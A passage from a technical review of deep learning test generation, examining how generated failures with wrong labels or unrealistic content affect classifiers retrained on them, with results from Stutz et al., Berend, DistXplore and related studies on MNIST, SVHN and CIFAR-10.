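| DeepXplore, MNIST | 7,452 | 648 | 1,900 |
| Sinvad, MNIST | 5,800 | 4,200 | 0 |
| DLFuzz, SVHN | 4,800 | 4,800 | 400 |
| Sinvad, SVHN | 810 | 8,190 | 1,000 |

(The numbers are only rough, since the audit used only 5s as seeds and left out disputed pictures.)

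With Sinvad's digits, 4,200 wrong labels would make up 6% of the enlarged MNIST training set of 70,000 pictures. If they were spread evenly over all kinds of digit, the correct labels would easily outnumber them. But a search for failures produces pictures near the border between two classes, where there are few real examples. With the usual training loss, if a network can't tell a group of pictures apart, its best score for a label is that label's share of the group:

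$$\text{score for the wrong label} = \frac{w}{w + r},$$

where $w$ is the number of pictures in the group with the wrong label and $r$ is the number with the right one. Suppose the training set contains 100 sixes with an unusually small loop, and the generator adds 300 similar sixes that still carry the label 5. The best score for "5" is now 0.75, so the retrained network will misclassify real sixes that it used to get right.

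Testing on held-out failures would hide this damage, because their labels are wrong in the same way. On Sinvad's house numbers, a network that read every readable picture correctly would agree with the copied label on 8.1% of them. Even if it also matched the label of every unreadable picture, it would score only 18.1%. A network that had learned the generator's mistakes could score close to 100%. A large gain on held-out failures is therefore evidence of improvement only if someone has checked their labels.

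### Failures unlike any real input

An unreadable picture does a different kind of harm from a readable digit with the wrong label. If the generator has turned a 5 almost completely black, there is no correct digit to learn, and the network has to use some of its capacity to link a dark rectangle to the label 5. This may do little damage if no camera ever produces such a picture and the network has capacity to spare. A readable digit with the wrong label probably does more harm than an unreadable picture.

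Some evidence suggests that training on unlikely inputs harms a network even when people can read the inputs and the labels are right. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) compares two ways of training on failures. The ordinary way, adversarial training, changes pixels directly. In the paper's version, half of the training pictures were clean, and the other half were altered to make the network fail, with each pixel changed by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. These changes look like random noise, and Stutz and colleagues found that the altered pictures leave the manifold of meaningful pictures.

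The network then has to learn the noise patterns as well as the task. On an artificial dataset of letters in 1,000 fonts, it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many training images as a normally trained network to reach the same accuracy. On EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, the need for extra images was less clear, possibly because the noise helped prevent overfitting.

Their alternative searches for failures on the manifold:

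$$\min_{w} \sum_{n} \max_{\lVert \zeta \rVert_\infty \le \eta} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\text{dec}(z_n + \zeta); w),\, y_n\big).$$

Here $z_n$ is the latent code of training picture $n$, $y_n$ is its label, dec is the decoder of a generative model, and $f$ is the network with weights $w$. The inner step searches for the latent shift $\zeta$ that gives the highest loss $\mathcal{L}$, with no coordinate moving by more than $\eta = 0.3$. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The search is repeated as the network changes, so it looks for new failures rather than relying on a set collected once.

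Stutz and colleagues also took precautions against wrong labels. They count a picture as an on-manifold failure only if its original label is still the most probable one, which is close to what this reference calls a true failure. In practice, they trained a separate generative model for each class, so a search starting from a 5 used a decoder trained only on 5s. This makes a change of label less likely but can't rule it out, and their examples include a misshapen A.

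Training this way lowered the error rate on ordinary test images. The benefit was largest on the artificial letters, where the manifold was known exactly, and when there were few training images (the range tested was 250 to 40,000). It was still clear on EMNIST but weakened on FashionMNIST and on photographs of faces, where the generative models were worse. Replacing the generative model with shifts, rotations, scaling and shearing, chosen to make the network fail, restored the benefit on EMNIST and FashionMNIST and worked better than applying the same kinds of change at random.

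Stutz and colleagues argue that training on valid failures should reduce test errors in general, because a plausible image that keeps its label but is misclassified by the network is an ordinary test error. Their results are the best evidence that valid failures help, because the search did not generate the test images. But those images came from the same distribution as the training data, so the results can't show whether accuracy would also improve in snow or with a new camera.

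### Familiar failures or varied ones?

In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) studied filtering by likelihood using 451 experimental configurations, 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. Taking the data distribution into account in testing and retraining beat retraining without it by up to 21.5%, though the typical advantage could be much smaller.

In 2021, Berend compared three ways of choosing 10,000 generated failures to add to the original training set: at random, only from those an out-of-distribution detector had accepted, and only from those it had rejected. The test set was 2,000 other generated failures. The network retrained on accepted failures was 10.05% more accurate than the one retrained on random failures. When only rejected failures were added, accuracy "decreases on average by 54.62%".

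If the 54.62% drop is in accuracy on the 2,000 held-out failures, it must be relative to another retrained network. The original network had misclassified those pictures, so its accuracy on them was about zero and could not fall. The drop would then mean that retraining on the rejected failures helped much less than retraining on the others, not that it made the network worse than before.

The choice of test set may also explain part of that difference. The detector accepted about 90% of failures in three of Berend's four settings, so the held-out failures probably resembled the accepted group more than the rejected one. The comparison includes no results on ordinary or fresh real pictures, and nobody checked the labels.

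Wang and colleagues' results with DistXplore favour variety over likelihood in generated inputs. They built a training set from all 90 pairs of a true class and a target class, such as 5s altered to resemble 6s. For each pair, they chose 100 altered pictures at each of ten levels of resemblance to the target, for 90,000 in total. They allowed each competing tool the same number.

Their test set was better designed than most. It contained 36,000 failures, 9,000 from each of four families of tools, and used different seeds from the training pictures. The results below are for one CIFAR-10 network. DeepHunter is a coverage-guided generator that rotates, shifts and recolours pictures, and PGD is the gradient attack mentioned earlier.

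| Retrained on failures from | Accuracy on DistXplore's failures | On gradient attacks | On DeepHunter's failures | On distribution-aware tools' failures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistXplore | 59% | 75% | 38% | 83% | 64% |
| DeepHunter | 36% | 66% | 37% | 73% | 53% |
| DeepHunter guided by surprise | 47% | 55% | 28% | 80% | 53% |
| PGD | 7% | 95% | 9% | 53% | 41% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 4% | 60% | 6% | 51% | 30% |

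The paper does not report the averages. It gives DistXplore an overall score of 83% on this network, the same as its score on failures from distribution-aware tools alone, although the four families are supposed to count equally.

Retraining on PGD's failures worked very well against gradient attacks but hardly at all against rotated or shifted pictures. DistXplore had an advantage on its own kind of failure, but it still leads DeepHunter by 65% to 59% when those failures are excluded. It ranked first on all ten networks by the paper's overall scores. Variety of target classes seems to matter most. Averaged over the ten networks, accuracy was 79% with the full mixture, 74% with only one level of resemblance for each target, and 65% with only one target class.

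These results are weaker evidence against staying in distribution. The method by Huang and colleagues makes only tiny changes to pixels, so its network was never trained on rotated pictures. The network's low scores may reflect the kinds of change the method uses much more than likelihood. DeepHunter and DistXplore use the same kinds of change, so the gap between them, 11 points on average, is a fairer measure of what variety adds.

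Other work also supports retraining on varied inputs. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018), retraining on inputs from the full range of surprise gave the best results in 13 of 23 configurations, more than any narrower range. For one attack on an MNIST network, accuracy was 28.69% with the full range and 15.60% with the narrowest. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) recommends diverse inputs for retraining when the tester can select many.

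The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Familiar training examples did best in Berend's tests, where the failures were probably mostly familiar too, while a mixture did best when Wang and colleagues tested on a mixture. Neither result shows which network would make fewer mistakes in use. A developer who expects fog and tilted cameras has good reason to train on varied failures if the labels are right. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of their failures for validity, but they do not describe relabelling the pictures they trained on.

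### Has anyone compared checked and unchecked failures?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a network retrained on human-checked failures with one retrained on unfiltered failures from the same generator. How much invalid failures harm the retrained network is therefore unknown, although the number of wrong labels can be estimated.

Recent retraining experiments mostly compare ways to select failures, and they share the problem of how to measure improvement. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) tests retrained networks on a random tenth of each generated adversarial dataset. Its method for ranking inputs by usefulness usually improved accuracy more than the alternatives did, though retraining sometimes reduced accuracy.

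*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) tests a network that labels the terrain in pictures of Mars, using new pictures made by passing simulated scenes through a GAN. Retraining on the original and generated pictures together worked better than retraining on the originals alone, a control that many other experiments lack, so extra training time can't easily explain the gain. The median gain was 0.03 in mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the correct ones (1 is a perfect match).

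The simulator supplies the correct regions for the generated pictures, so the risk of wrong labels here comes from the GAN. The paper acknowledges that pictures from CycleGAN, one of its two GANs, are not guaranteed to match the simulator's labels. If CycleGAN draws rock where the simulator had sand, retraining teaches the network to label that rock as sand.
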